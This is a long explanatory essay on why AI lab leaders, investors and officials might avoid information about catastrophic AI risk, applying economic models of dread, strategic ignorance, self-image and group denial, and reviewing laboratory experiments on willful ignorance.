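# Information avoidance about catastrophic AI risk among lab leaders, investors and officials

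## What information avoidance is, and what AI leaders have acknowledged

Information avoidance is the choice not to learn something that one knows to exist and could learn for free. Economists and psychologists have mostly studied it in people who put off medical tests or stop checking their investments when markets fall. The question now arises for artificial intelligence because many of the people who warn of catastrophic AI risk (the risk that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale) also build the technology. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. All three head frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should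 be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people who work in AI signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. By October 2023, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10% to 25%.

AI leaders gave stronger warnings in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Altman said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable, according to Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026). Their companies kept building, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh asked what it means to warn of a catastrophe while competing to make the technology more powerful. These leaders may avoid looking closely at the danger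 they describe, but other explanations also fit their conduct and call for different remedies.

### Two criteria and several tactics

On the standard economic account, information is worth having only so far as it leads to better decisions, and a person who cannot use it loses nothing by ignoring it. Nobody should turn down free and useful information, then, unless ignorance brings some strategic advantage. People turn it down anyway, and Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, reviewed the research on why. To separate avoidance from the countless ordinary cases in which people fail to find something out, they set two conditions, both necessary:

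1. The person is aware that the information is available.
2. The person has free access to it, or would avoid it even if access were free.

A person can be aware that information exists without knowing its content, as when a university teacher knows that there are student ratings but not whether they are flattering. People can also avoid information when they already know or expect its content. Someone who is quite sure that their bank account is empty may still not log in to see the balance, and a leader who already expects bad news can avoid it too.

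The condition about cost is harder to establish, because getting most information takes money or time. A patient who skips an expensive medical test may object to the price, dread the result, or both. Golman and colleagues note that people can even tell themselves the price was the reason when the real reason was dread. The clear cases are those in which the test is free or people give up money to stay ignorant. Cases at frontier labs are rarely that clear. A thorough safety evaluation takes staff and computing time and may delay a release, so a lab that skips one always has an ordinary reason to give.

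The most obvious way to avoid information is not to look at it, like the teacher who leaves the ratings unopened. People can also obtain information but not attend to it, as when someone finishes a worrying article and then avoids thinking about it. A third tactic is biased interpretation. For example, the family of a soldier missing in action may refuse to accept the death despite overwhelming evidence. People also forget information, partly by choosing what to rehearse. Someone who keeps reminders only of happy events makes the painful ones easier to forget.

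Golman and colleagues also describe self-handicapping, a tactic in which people choose tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for them, so that they learn little about their ability. A company could do much the same by choosing safety tests that its model is certain to pass.

### Motivated discounting and normalcy bias

Biased interpretation counts as avoidance in that review, but it helps to treat it separately as motivated discounting, which means giving unwelcome evidence less weight than equally strong welcome evidence. A person can do this even after reading every report, so rules that force people to read the reports would not prevent it.

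Giving alarming evidence too little weight can greatly distort a leader's estimate of risk, even if the leader reads all the evidence. In Bayesian reasoning, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An alarming test result with a ratio of 3 should raise the odds to 3 to 9, a chance of 25%. An equally strong reassuring result, with a ratio of one third, should then bring the estimate back to 10%. But if the leader counts alarming results at half strength and reassuring results at full strength, each alarming result multiplies the odds by only the square root of 3 (about 1.7). After one result of each kind, the estimate is about 6%. After ten of each, it is below 1 in 2,000, even though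 the evidence was balanced.

People differ in which news they find unwelcome. Sunstein and colleagues, in an online experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, gave people new estimates of how much the United States would warm by 2100. Those who doubted climate change lowered their forecasts when the news was good but did not change them when it was bad. Firm believers in climate change responded more to bad news than to good, apparently because a worse forecast confirmed what they already thought. People in the AI industry may not all prefer reassuring news either. An executive who has warned of catastrophe for years might find an alarming result easier to accept than a colleague who has promised customers a safe product.

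Normalcy bias is the tendency to treat a warning as a sign of ordinary conditions and so underrate the threat, as office workers do when they hear a fire alarm and assume it is a drill. It requires no motive, since the workers gain nothing from believing it is a drill and are relying on the many earlier alarms that did not signal a fire. A disinterested outsider with the same experience would make the same mistake, whereas motivated discounting should weaken once a person has no stake in the answer.

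### Acting on a risk one has acknowledged

AI leaders have been stating probabilities of things going wrong for several years. In July 2023 Amodei told a conference that there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that AI would go wrong, as Oreskovic reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (2023). That October, Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All* quoted him as giving a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation. In September 2025, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Journalists often present these numbers as the probability of human extinction, but Amodei's phrases cover a wider range of bad outcomes.

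Elon Musk, who founded the lab xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but remains optimistic that people will avert it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, quotes Altman on the dangers of humans losing control of AI and of AI concentrating enormous power in the hands of one person, company or country.

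Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising, meant to make the product seem so powerful that it frightens its makers. If so, the leaders do not believe what they say, and there is no puzzle to explain. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many readers took Hubinger's post as fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic's expected share sale. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not account for all the warnings. Amodei's figures predate the sale by three years (though his company was raising money then too), and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who runs no AI company, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction.

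If the statements are sincere, they count against the simplest charge of avoidance, because acting despite a known risk is not by itself avoidance. A surgeon who tells a patient that one operation in ten ends in death, and then operates, has compared that risk with the risk of leaving the patient alone. Amodei reasons in a similar way, arguing that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Musk gave a stranger reason, saying he had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Either position may be reckless, and the surgeon's patient has at least consented, but taking a reckless risk knowingly is a fault of judgement or ethics rather than avoidance. More evidence may not change what people do if they already put the danger at 25%.

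A leader who publicly states a general probability of AI catastrophe can still decline to read a particular memo, commission a test or ask what happened in an incident. Talking about catastrophe in the abstract might even make it easier to skip the details. So the useful evidence is what people did when specific information was available to them.

### Four rival explanations

Honest disagreement is the most charitable explanation. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk vary widely even among people with no lab to protect. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power within a century was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk below 0.01%, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has put it above 95%. The lab chiefs may differ among themselves as well.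 In *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, Shontell (2026) reports that Altman called a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade unacceptable and insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. This does not strictly contradict Amodei, whose range covers AI as a whole and a wider class of disasters, but the two sound quite far apart for people doing similar work on similar evidence. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether one of them is discounting the risk.

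Under the race explanation, leaders know the risk and continue because stopping alone would only hand the lead to a rival. Suppose five labs together create a 20% chance of catastrophe, and one of them stops. If the other four carry on at nearly the same speed, the chance might fall to 19%, while the lab that stopped would lose its revenue and its influence over how the others build. Every lab can reason this way, so all five continue, although each might prefer that all five slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry in these terms in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same week more than 1,200 lab employees, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary.

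A race can also lead people to stop looking at evidence about risk. If no finding would change the decision to continue, findings are useless on the standard account, and a leader who feels no dread may not bother to read them. An outsider would find this hard to distinguish from avoidance. The race is also a convenient excuse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and a slowdown that binds everyone could help whoever is ahead.

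Strategic ignorance means staying uninformed because knowing would create a duty, a liability or a competitive disadvantage. Golman and colleagues give the example of a union leader who does not poll members on management's first offer, because a negotiator who does not know how little they would accept can bargain harder. Similarly, a lab might not test for a dangerous capability because finding it would oblige the lab to delay a release under its safety framework, the published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Strategic ignorance can meet both criteria for information avoidance, so it is an alternative only to the explanation that leaders look away because the truth is painful. The remedy is also different, since changing the law or the framework could remove the motive. In a related behaviour, willful ignorance, people avoid information about how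 their choices harm others, which makes a selfish choice easier to excuse, as when prosperous people stay out of poor neighbourhoods.

Leaders may also miss information because their attention is limited. The head of a large company receives far more reports than anyone could read. Golman and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of neglect from avoidance, because reading one report means not reading another, so access is not free. An official who skips an AI risk assessment along with forty other documents is probably just busy, but one who reads everything except the risk assessment may be avoiding it.

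### Four tests

Four questions help to tell these explanations apart.

1. Did the person know that the information was available?
2. Would they still decline it if it had no legal or competitive consequences?
3. Do they demand more of bad news than of good?
4. Would their conduct change if the same limits bound their rivals?

The lab chiefs' signatures show that they knew of the general risk, but not that they knew of a particular test result or an employee's complaint. Showing that requires a record, such as an email, minutes or sworn testimony. Without one, limited attention and plain ignorance remain possible.

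Researchers can distinguish strategic ignorance from dread by removing the penalties for knowing and checking whether people still avoid the information. The same problem arises in research on medical testing, where a patient may refuse a free test for fear of higher insurance premiums rather than dread of the result. The closest equivalent in a company is a setting where a finding carries no penalty, such as a confidential reporting scheme. If managers eagerly look for risks there but not elsewhere, liability was probably deterring them.

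Motivated discounting is marked by unequal standards of proof, but unbiased people can apply unequal standards too. Someone who sincerely thinks catastrophe is very unlikely is right to question a surprising alarm more closely than an expected reassurance, and two unbiased people with different starting beliefs can draw opposite lessons from the same study. A fair test compares how a person treats good and bad news that would surprise them equally. If a lab reran every failed safety test but never a passed one, and the tests were equally good, its prior beliefs would be a weak defense.

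Leaders have so far answered the question about rivals, which bears on the race explanation, mostly with promises. In his essay, Amodei commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever other companies do, but he makes limits on the pace of progress depend on coordination. Altman told Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause development, and he hinted at a pact among the companies, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. The leaders' response to an achievable binding limit on every lab would be better evidence. A leader who had always blamed the race but lobbied against that limit would need another reason for continuing.

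## Models of why someone would refuse free information

Refusing free information is sometimes a mistake, but it can also serve a person's interests. In the standard account, free information cannot hurt. Economists have built several models that each change an assumption in that account to explain how refusing can help. This section applies each model to the same launch decision to show how much the change matters.

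### The standard account

Suppose a lab's new AI system is dangerous with probability 0.1. The lab's leader gains 100 from launching it if it is safe, loses 200 if it is dangerous, and gets nothing from delay. Without a test, launching has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, so the leader launches. A free and perfect test lets the leader launch only if the system is safe, which raises the expected payoff to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The value of information (the gain in expected payoff from learning something before choosing) is therefore 20.

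This gain can be zero but never negative. Someone who sees a result can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so after every possible result their best choice is at least as good as that default. The same must then be true on average:

E[max over actions of E(payoff | result)] ≥ max over actions of E(payoff)

The left side is the expected payoff of someone who chooses after seeing the result, and the right side is the expected payoff of someone who chooses before seeing it.

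Even an imperfect test that catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones is worth 7. But delaying is better than launching only if the chance of danger is above one third, and a leader who starts with odds of danger of 1 to 9 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4.5 to get there. If no result of a test could be that strong, the test is worth nothing and the leader loses nothing by skipping it.

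The proof assumes a lone decision maker who cares only about outcomes, is free to ignore the result and will choose well when the time comes. Golman and colleagues describe cases where these assumptions fail. Non-smokers who overestimate the dangers of smoking might avoid accurate figures for fear of being tempted to start. Ignorance can also protect a player from a rival's pressure. A firm might announce a large output to scare a competitor into producing less, but this fails if the competitor has committed itself to not finding out about the output.

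If bad news itself causes distress, the assumption that only outcomes matter fails. Bad news arrives one time in ten, so the leader gives up the information's gain of 20 only if the distress exceeds 200, which is also the loss from a dangerous launch. Whatever the probability of bad news, a leader who would otherwise launch refuses the information only if hearing that the system is dangerous would be worse for them than the consequences of launching it.

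### When a bad result removes a choice

Now suppose the leader earns 100 from launching even if the system is dangerous, because the harm falls on other people. The test is then worth nothing to the leader, who would launch whatever it showed. If a rule also requires the leader to stop after a bad result, testing lowers the expected payoff from 100 to 90. The leader therefore refuses to test, and the payoffs alone explain why. The theorem still holds, because it assumes the leader is free to ignore the result, and the rule removes that freedom. This is the simplest form of strategic ignorance, and a duty to disclose results can discourage testing in the same way.

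A leader in this position who has to run a test will prefer a poor one, because a test that catches only a fifth of dangerous systems lowers the expected payoff by 2 instead of 10.

Suppose a dangerous launch also costs the rest of society 1,000. A blind launch then costs other people 100 on average, which a perfect test followed by a delay would save. The stop rule gives its leader a gain of 10 from refusing, so the net loss to society is 90. Compare a leader who bears the 200 loss personally, faces no stop rule and would feel distress worth 300 at a bad result. For this leader testing is worth 90 − 30 = 60 and a blind launch 70, so refusing again brings a gain of 10 and a net social loss of 90. (If we leave the leader's distress out of the sum, the loss is 120.)

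The two refusals look alike from outside and do society the same harm, but a change in the rules would affect them differently. Abolishing the stop rule would remove one leader's reason for refusing the test, but that leader would launch even after a bad result, so other people would still lose 100 on average. Keeping the rule and charging that leader for part of the damage would work better. Once the leader stands to lose more than 100 from a dangerous launch, a tenth of the harm to society, testing becomes a better choice for the leader than launching blind. The other leader, who dreads the result, already expects to lose 200 from a dangerous launch and still refuses the test.

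### Dread and anticipatory utility

*Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends the usual theory of choice under risk to include anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress people feel now from what they believe about the future. *Health anxiety and patient behavior* (Kőszegi, 2003) applies the idea to a patient who can learn a diagnosis for free before choosing a treatment. Her utility depends on how healthy she expects to be, given what she knows.

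Information cannot make the leader more hopeful on average. In the launch example, a perfect test lowers her estimate of danger from 10% to zero nine times in ten and raises it to 100% one time in ten, so the average is still 10%. If her feelings rise and fall in proportion to her prospects, the good and bad surprises cancel out. If her utility is concave, so that a fall in prospects hurts more than an equal rise pleases, the surprises lower her utility on average. She then wants the information only if it improves her decision enough to make up for this loss.

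For example, suppose the leader's feelings follow the expected payoff, but each point below 50 counts seven times as much as a point above it. An expected payoff of 70 feels like 70 and one of 100 feels like 100, but zero feels like 50 − 7 × 50 = −300. Without the test, the leader stays at 70. With the test, the average feeling is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, so the leader refuses. Following Kőszegi, we can split this drop from 70 to 60 into two parts. Better decisions raise the average payoff from 70 to 90, a gain of 20. But the leader now faces a gamble between 100 and zero instead of a certain 90, which lowers the average feeling by 30.

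Kőszegi also shows when dread should not keep people away:

- People almost always accept news that can only move their expectations slightly, because over a short stretch even a curved utility function is nearly straight.
- If every diagnosis is fully treatable, there is no bad news to fear. The same would hold for a lab that could cheaply repair any flaw it found.
- Dread of information cannot explain neglect of precautions that require none, such as washing hands. A lab that leaves its computers poorly guarded needs another excuse.
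- Under fairly restrictive conditions, a patient who is willing to see any doctor prefers the best one.

In the launch example, a leader who put the chance of danger above one third would delay without a test, so a test could only bring good news. Dread therefore deters a leader from testing only if they would otherwise launch, which is when a warning would be most useful.

The main objection to concave utility is that it predicts too much avoidance. Golman and colleagues cite an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter in which people paid for information that could not change their best choice, apparently out of curiosity. They also cite Eliaz and Spiegler's argument that, in models of this kind, a dislike of information should not depend on what a person already believes. But people seem to avoid information more when they expect it to be bad. So dread can explain a refusal, but explaining who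 refuses and when also requires another factor, such as attention or the wish to stay optimistic.

### Protecting a self-image

The harm to other people entered the launch example only as a cost that the leader ignored. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, studied people who care somewhat about others and also want to think well of themselves. In their model people cannot observe their own motives directly and judge them by what they do. The utility function is

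u = a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ]

Here a is 1 if the person takes a costly action that may help others and 0 if not, c is the action's cost, W is the benefit to others and θ is how much the person cares about that benefit. Getting the information (I = 1) costs k, which may be zero. The last term represents self-image, where E[θ] is the person's later estimate of their own θ, based on what they knew and did, and μ is how much that estimate matters to them.

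In *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), Grossman and van der Weele argue that chosen ignorance can serve as an excuse because it damages self-image less than knowingly doing harm. People who knowingly do harm look completely selfish, even to themselves. Those who avoid finding out belong to a mixed group, including some who would have done the right thing had they known, so they can hold on to the idea that they would have too.

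That idea is true for some people. Suppose the leader again earns 100 from any launch and no rule requires a stop. Self-respect is worth 60 to a leader who tests and then acts well, 20 to one who never looks and nothing to one who knowingly launches a dangerous system. Sparing other people from harm is worth a further 45. After a bad result this leader would stop, because 45 + 60 = 105 is more than the 100 from launching. If the chance of danger is 80%, launching without a test gives 100 + 20 = 120. Testing gives 100 + 60 = 160 if the system is safe and 105 if it is dangerous, an average of 116. The leader therefore refuses the test, even though they would have acted on the result.

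Grossman and van der Weele prove that people will choose ignorance in this way when the chance of harm is high enough. At the original 10%, the same leader would average about 155 from testing, because the result would probably be clean and the leader would then gain self-respect without giving anything up. Self-image is therefore a poor explanation for refusing a test that will probably come back clean, but a better one for declining to investigate a complaint that is probably true.

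### Denial that spreads through a group

Each of these leaders decides alone, but a real one works among colleagues and rivals who have seen the same warnings. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, modelled people in a joint project who all receive the same public signal. Nobody has private information, so they cannot be copying others who might know more, as in ordinary herding. The model works in four steps:

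1. The signal is good or bad, and everyone sees it.
2. After a bad signal, each member either accepts it or explains it away. Bénabou calls these responses realism and denial.
3. Realists stop, while deniers put more effort into the project. Until the outcome is known, all of them feel hope or dread about it.
4. The project pays off or fails, and each member's payoff depends partly on what the others did.

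Suppose five managers have payoffs like those in the launch example. The signal is good with probability 0.9. If all five carry on, each gains 100 after a good signal and loses 200 after a bad one, and each manager's effort accounts for a fifth of that result. Effort lowers a manager's utility by 10. Anticipation has a weight of 0.3, so expecting a payoff of 100 is worth 30 now. After a bad signal, one manager's total utility depends on the other four as follows.

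| This manager's response | The other four accept the news | The other four deny it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepts it | 0 | −208 |
| Denies it | −20 | −189 |

Denial reduces the manager's payoff by 50 in either column, 10 from wasted effort and 40 from their own fifth of the loss. The emotional benefit differs. Among realists, everyone stops, so there is nothing to dread, and denial offers only the hope of 100, worth 30. Among deniers, the other four will reduce this manager's payoff by 160 whatever happens, and accepting the news means dreading that loss, which takes away another 48 now. Denial avoids this dread and adds hope worth only 21, because people who habitually explain away bad news cannot fully trust their memory of good news. The emotional benefit among deniers is therefore 69, which is more than the 50 lost through denial.

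With these numbers, either realism or denial can sustain itself in a group, even with the same people and the same evidence. Bénabou calls this principle "Mutually Assured Delusion". Denial spreads when other people's denial makes the truth worse to face. When other people's optimism does some good even after bad news, as in a sports team, each member instead becomes more willing to be realistic.

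Both outcomes are possible only if members depend on each other enough. Bénabou's condition is

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

where q is the probability of a good signal, θ_H and θ_L are the project's values after good and bad signals, and 1 − α is the share of a member's payoff that depends on the others. With the managers' numbers it becomes 30 < 200(1 − α), so the others must control more than 15% of each member's fate. Here they control 80%. The weight on anticipation must also fall in a middle range, from about 0.22 to 0.5. Below it everyone is realistic, and above it everyone denies.

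A group in denial is worse off on average, by 27 per manager in this example, even counting the pleasure of hope. Its members might therefore agree in advance to protect dissenters, but once bad news arrives, people who value hope highly enough will all prefer not to listen. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra. He also finds that attitudes spread mainly downwards, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's delusions, while a worker's delusions do the manager little harm. The projects most at risk of collective denial involve new and complex technology that is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster, with participants who cannot easily leave. That describes a frontier lab well, although Bénabou was writing about banks and companies like Enron. He noted that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market, so the evidence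 there came from case studies and official inquiries.

In a second version of the model, people refuse to look at the signal instead of denying it afterwards. A less anxious leader in the launch example might count points below 50 four times as much as points above. With no rivals, testing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75 to this leader and launching without testing is worth 70, so the leader tests. But rivals may be launching similar systems without testing, and if the danger is real, their launches will cost this leader another 100. Launching without testing is then worth 60. A bad test result would mean expecting −100, which feels like −550, so testing is worth only 35 and the leader refuses. A loss of about 17 from the rivals' launches would have been enough to change the leader's decision.

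Contagious avoidance makes it harder to tell avoidance from the race explanation by asking whether leaders would act differently if their rivals faced the same limits. The race explanation predicts that they would, and so does contagious avoidance, because limits on rivals would also make the truth less frightening.

### Learning about rivals

A race also creates a different kind of information, about how capable the other labs are. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models competitors who can gain speed by giving up safety, where an unsafe technology may cause a disaster that harms them all. It compares races in which capabilities are unknown, privately known or publicly known.

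When labs publish their capabilities and discover they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader can be careful and still expect to win, and the laggard has little chance of catching up. If they discover they are close, they may cut corners to win. In this model, openness increases the risk only when a race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. It reduces the risk in less decisive races. This qualifies the 2016 conclusion of Armstrong and colleagues that public information is more dangerous than private information.

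Publishing how close two labs are in a race can raise or lower the risk of disaster, as some invented figures show. Suppose the labs are equally likely to be close or far apart, and the risk is 10% if neither knows which. If they find out, the risk might be 20% when they are close and 2% when they are far apart. That averages 11%, so publishing would raise the risk. In a less decisive race, the risk might be 8% if neither knows, and if they find out, 12% when they are close and 2% when they are far apart. That averages 7%, so publishing would lower the risk.

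Nobody in this model refuses information, and the information is about rivals' strength rather than the danger of one's own system. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate. When a lab publishes a test result showing that its system can do something dangerous, competitors also learn how advanced the system is. A lab could therefore have a respectable reason to keep a result private, but that reason would not justify never running the test.

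### Predictions that separate the models

The timing of an offer can help show whether a leader refuses information out of dread or to protect a self-image. Suppose someone offers the leader the test result after an irreversible launch, with no penalty attached. A leader driven by dread should refuse even more firmly than before, since the result can still hurt but can no longer help. A leader protecting a self-image has already made the moral choice and is now free to be curious. Grossman and van der Weele predicted that more people would look after deciding than before, the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted the information only to choose well. They also predicted that some people would pay to stay ignorant even with nobody watching, which would rule out concern for reputation as the reason. Exley and Kessler (2023) later designed a more direct experiment to test whether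 image concerns drive avoidance.

The stop rule is the only model in which refusal comes from the job rather than the person holding it, so a new leader with no fear of bad news and no interest in feeling virtuous would make the same choice. It also predicts a preference for weak tests, whereas in Kőszegi's model a person who tests voluntarily wants the most accurate result. A lab that runs many safety tests but avoids the most revealing ones is therefore more likely to be trying to avoid an obligation than to avoid being frightened.

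In Bénabou's model, the same person can face the facts in one organisation and deny them in another, with no change in temperament, penalties or evidence. An executive who moves from a lab in denial to a realistic one should therefore start taking warnings seriously, if colleagues' mistakes could do the executive serious harm. The race model's distinctive prediction is that publishing an accurate, universally accepted ranking of the labs makes disaster more likely when the leaders are nearly level and a small lead decides the race.

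## Laboratory experiments on choosing not to know

An experimenter can make information free, attach no penalty to learning it and assign people to conditions at random, so a refusal to look has fewer possible causes than it would in a company. Researchers have tested several models of avoidance this way, mostly on students and online workers playing for small sums.

### A game with a built-in excuse

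Much of this work uses a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). One player chooses between options A and B, which set the payoffs for that player and an anonymous recipient. The chooser always gets $6 from A and $5 from B. A coin toss decides whether the recipient also gets more from A or instead gets more from B.

| Option | If interests conflict (chooser / recipient) | If interests agree (chooser / recipient) |
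|---|---:|---:|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In the baseline condition, choosers knew that interests conflicted, and 74% of them gave up a dollar so that the recipient would get $5. In another condition, they did not know the result of the coin toss but could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44% never clicked. When interests did conflict in this second condition, only 37% chose the generous option.

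If the chooser doesn't look, taking A is no worse for the recipient than taking B, since the recipient gets $3 on average either way. Someone who looks and always picks the option that gives the recipient $5 earns $5.50 on average, instead of the $6 from taking A without looking. The harm therefore comes from not looking, which saves the chooser 50 cents on average and costs the recipient $2.

Among choosers who looked and found a conflict, 75% were generous, about the same as in the baseline, while none of those who stayed ignorant were. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people in the baseline had been fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

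Clicking a button takes some effort and delays the payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment with the same title, removed that difference by giving choosers two folders that took equal effort to open, one showing the recipient's payoffs and one hiding them. The experimenters could not tell who had opened which. Still, 53% chose not to know, and generosity in the conflict version fell from 78% to 22%. Those last two percentages come from about nine people each, which is enough to show that the effect can persist under a stricter design but too few to estimate its size reliably.

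*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in games of this type. About 40% avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when they received it automatically. The original experiment had found a drop more than twice as large.

Avoidance rates also vary widely around the average. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found rates from 16% to 73% across 14 published articles, and they list studies conducted in Norway and studies using charitable donations that found no effect. People are more likely to stay ignorant under time pressure and more likely to look at the information when fairness costs them less. Small changes in the wording of the question can change the rate a great deal.

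### How much of the avoidance is an excuse

*Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews a family of theories that includes the self-image model, in which ignorance lets people act selfishly without feeling selfish. Researchers used to gauge this motive by comparing the share of people who avoid the information with the share who choose selfishly when they have it, which were 44% and 26% in the original game. The 18-point difference seemed to consist of people who would have acted on the information and therefore wanted an excuse not to have it.

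But some of the people who avoided the information may have been confused, lazy or inattentive. Exley and Kessler tested this with a control condition in which the chooser's payoff went to another participant. These choosers had nothing to gain from either option, so they needed no excuse for being selfish. Across six studies, 62% to 73% of people avoided the information in the ordinary game, and 41% to 56% avoided it in the control. Image concerns therefore accounted for only 14% to 34% of the avoidance. The older comparison would have put their share at 40% to 56%.

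Exley and Kessler ran another version in which the chooser received both payoffs, to test whether people are less attentive when none of the money is theirs. Someone who looked could earn $1.05 on average, while someone who did not could expect at most 90 cents. Still, 55% did not look, almost the same share as in the control. These people neglected free information that would have made them better off, and they had nobody else to feel guilty about.

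How the experimenters asked the question had a larger effect. In the ordinary game, participants could choose A or B immediately or reveal the payoffs first. When Exley and Kessler required participants to first say whether they wanted to know the payoffs, avoidance fell from 65% to 21%. Most of the drop probably occurred because the question drew attention to the option of revealing the payoffs, rather than because it made ignorance a weaker excuse, since avoidance also fell from 45% to 20% in a version where participants had no selfish choice to excuse. Similarly, a manager who never opens an incident report may not have decided against reading it, and would have to decide if someone asked for a yes or no.

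Small financial incentives can also affect whether people choose to know. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) studied people's willingness to pay to remain ignorant about a donation. Demand for ignorance fell by about half when people were paid a small amount to learn the facts instead of being charged a small amount. Telling people that others strongly approved of finding out had little effect.

These games do not show whether people who avoid information would act on it if they got it. Epperson and Gerster (2026), in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, studied this with students who ate at university canteens. Epperson's doctoral dissertation describes an earlier version, in which 330 students chose between two five-minute virtual-reality videos. One showed the living conditions of pigs on intensive farms. The other was a tour of the German central bank that all the students had just watched.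 About 30% preferred to watch the bank tour again even when both options paid the same.

A random draw then set the payments for each video, so some students with the same preferences watched different videos. Seeing the farms made students about 12 percentage points less likely to choose a voucher for a meal with meat. In the canteens, where the researchers tracked purchases through payment cards, meat consumption fell by 6 to 9 points.

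Epperson and Gerster found that the students who had preferred not to see the farms responded especially strongly to the video. This fits the idea that some people avoid information because they would feel obliged to act on it, although a few may just have wanted to avoid distressing pictures. But the effect disappeared within two weeks. A leader who reluctantly attends a frightening briefing might similarly change plans and then return to the old ones, unless the decision takes effect before the impression fades.

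### News that threatens oneself

In the moral games, the bad news is about someone else. Dread should matter more when the news is about the person deciding, as in a medical test. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2017) let participants give up $10 to avoid a test for herpes. About 5% paid to avoid a test for the type that usually causes cold sores, and about 16% paid to avoid one for the more feared type, which usually causes genital herpes. Kőszegi's model predicts this higher rate for the more frightening disease, though most participants did not pay to avoid even that test.

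Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied threats to people's pride. They ranked participants in groups of ten by intelligence or by how attractive other people found them. Each participant estimated their own rank, learned whether they ranked above or below another randomly chosen member of the group, and updated the estimate. Participants then repeated the process with further comparisons.

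This design gives every participant a correct answer. Someone who considers all ten ranks equally likely starts with an expected rank of 5.5. A person of rank r loses a comparison with probability (r − 1)/9, so by Bayes' rule one loss should move the expected rank to about 7.3, and one win should move it to about 3.7. People followed the rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news their updates were much less predictable and did not properly reflect the strength of the evidence, and they became averse to learning more. In a neutral control, where the ranking had nothing to do with the participants' qualities, good and bad news had similar effects.

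The same people therefore discounted bad news and tried to avoid hearing more of it. *Managing Self-Confidence* also reports that people gave positive feedback about their ability more weight than negative feedback, and that less confident people were more likely to be averse to getting any feedback. If a company relies on its most worried managers to ask for a test, those managers might be the ones who least want the result.

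Fear can affect even simple perception. Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which meant that they might get an electric shock. People were worse at recognising these patterns, even though their answers had no effect on the shock. In other experiments, patterns that signalled a monetary loss had a similar effect, but the bias disappeared when the patterns signalled gains.

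The researchers also tested whether paying more for correct answers would remove the bias. Higher pay helped when extra effort could make the evidence clearer, but made little difference when a pattern stayed ambiguous however hard people looked at it. This weakens the argument that executives have too much at stake to fool themselves. High stakes might get a lab leader to check a calculation properly, but much of the evidence on catastrophic AI risk stays ambiguous even after careful study.

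### Reading the same evidence differently

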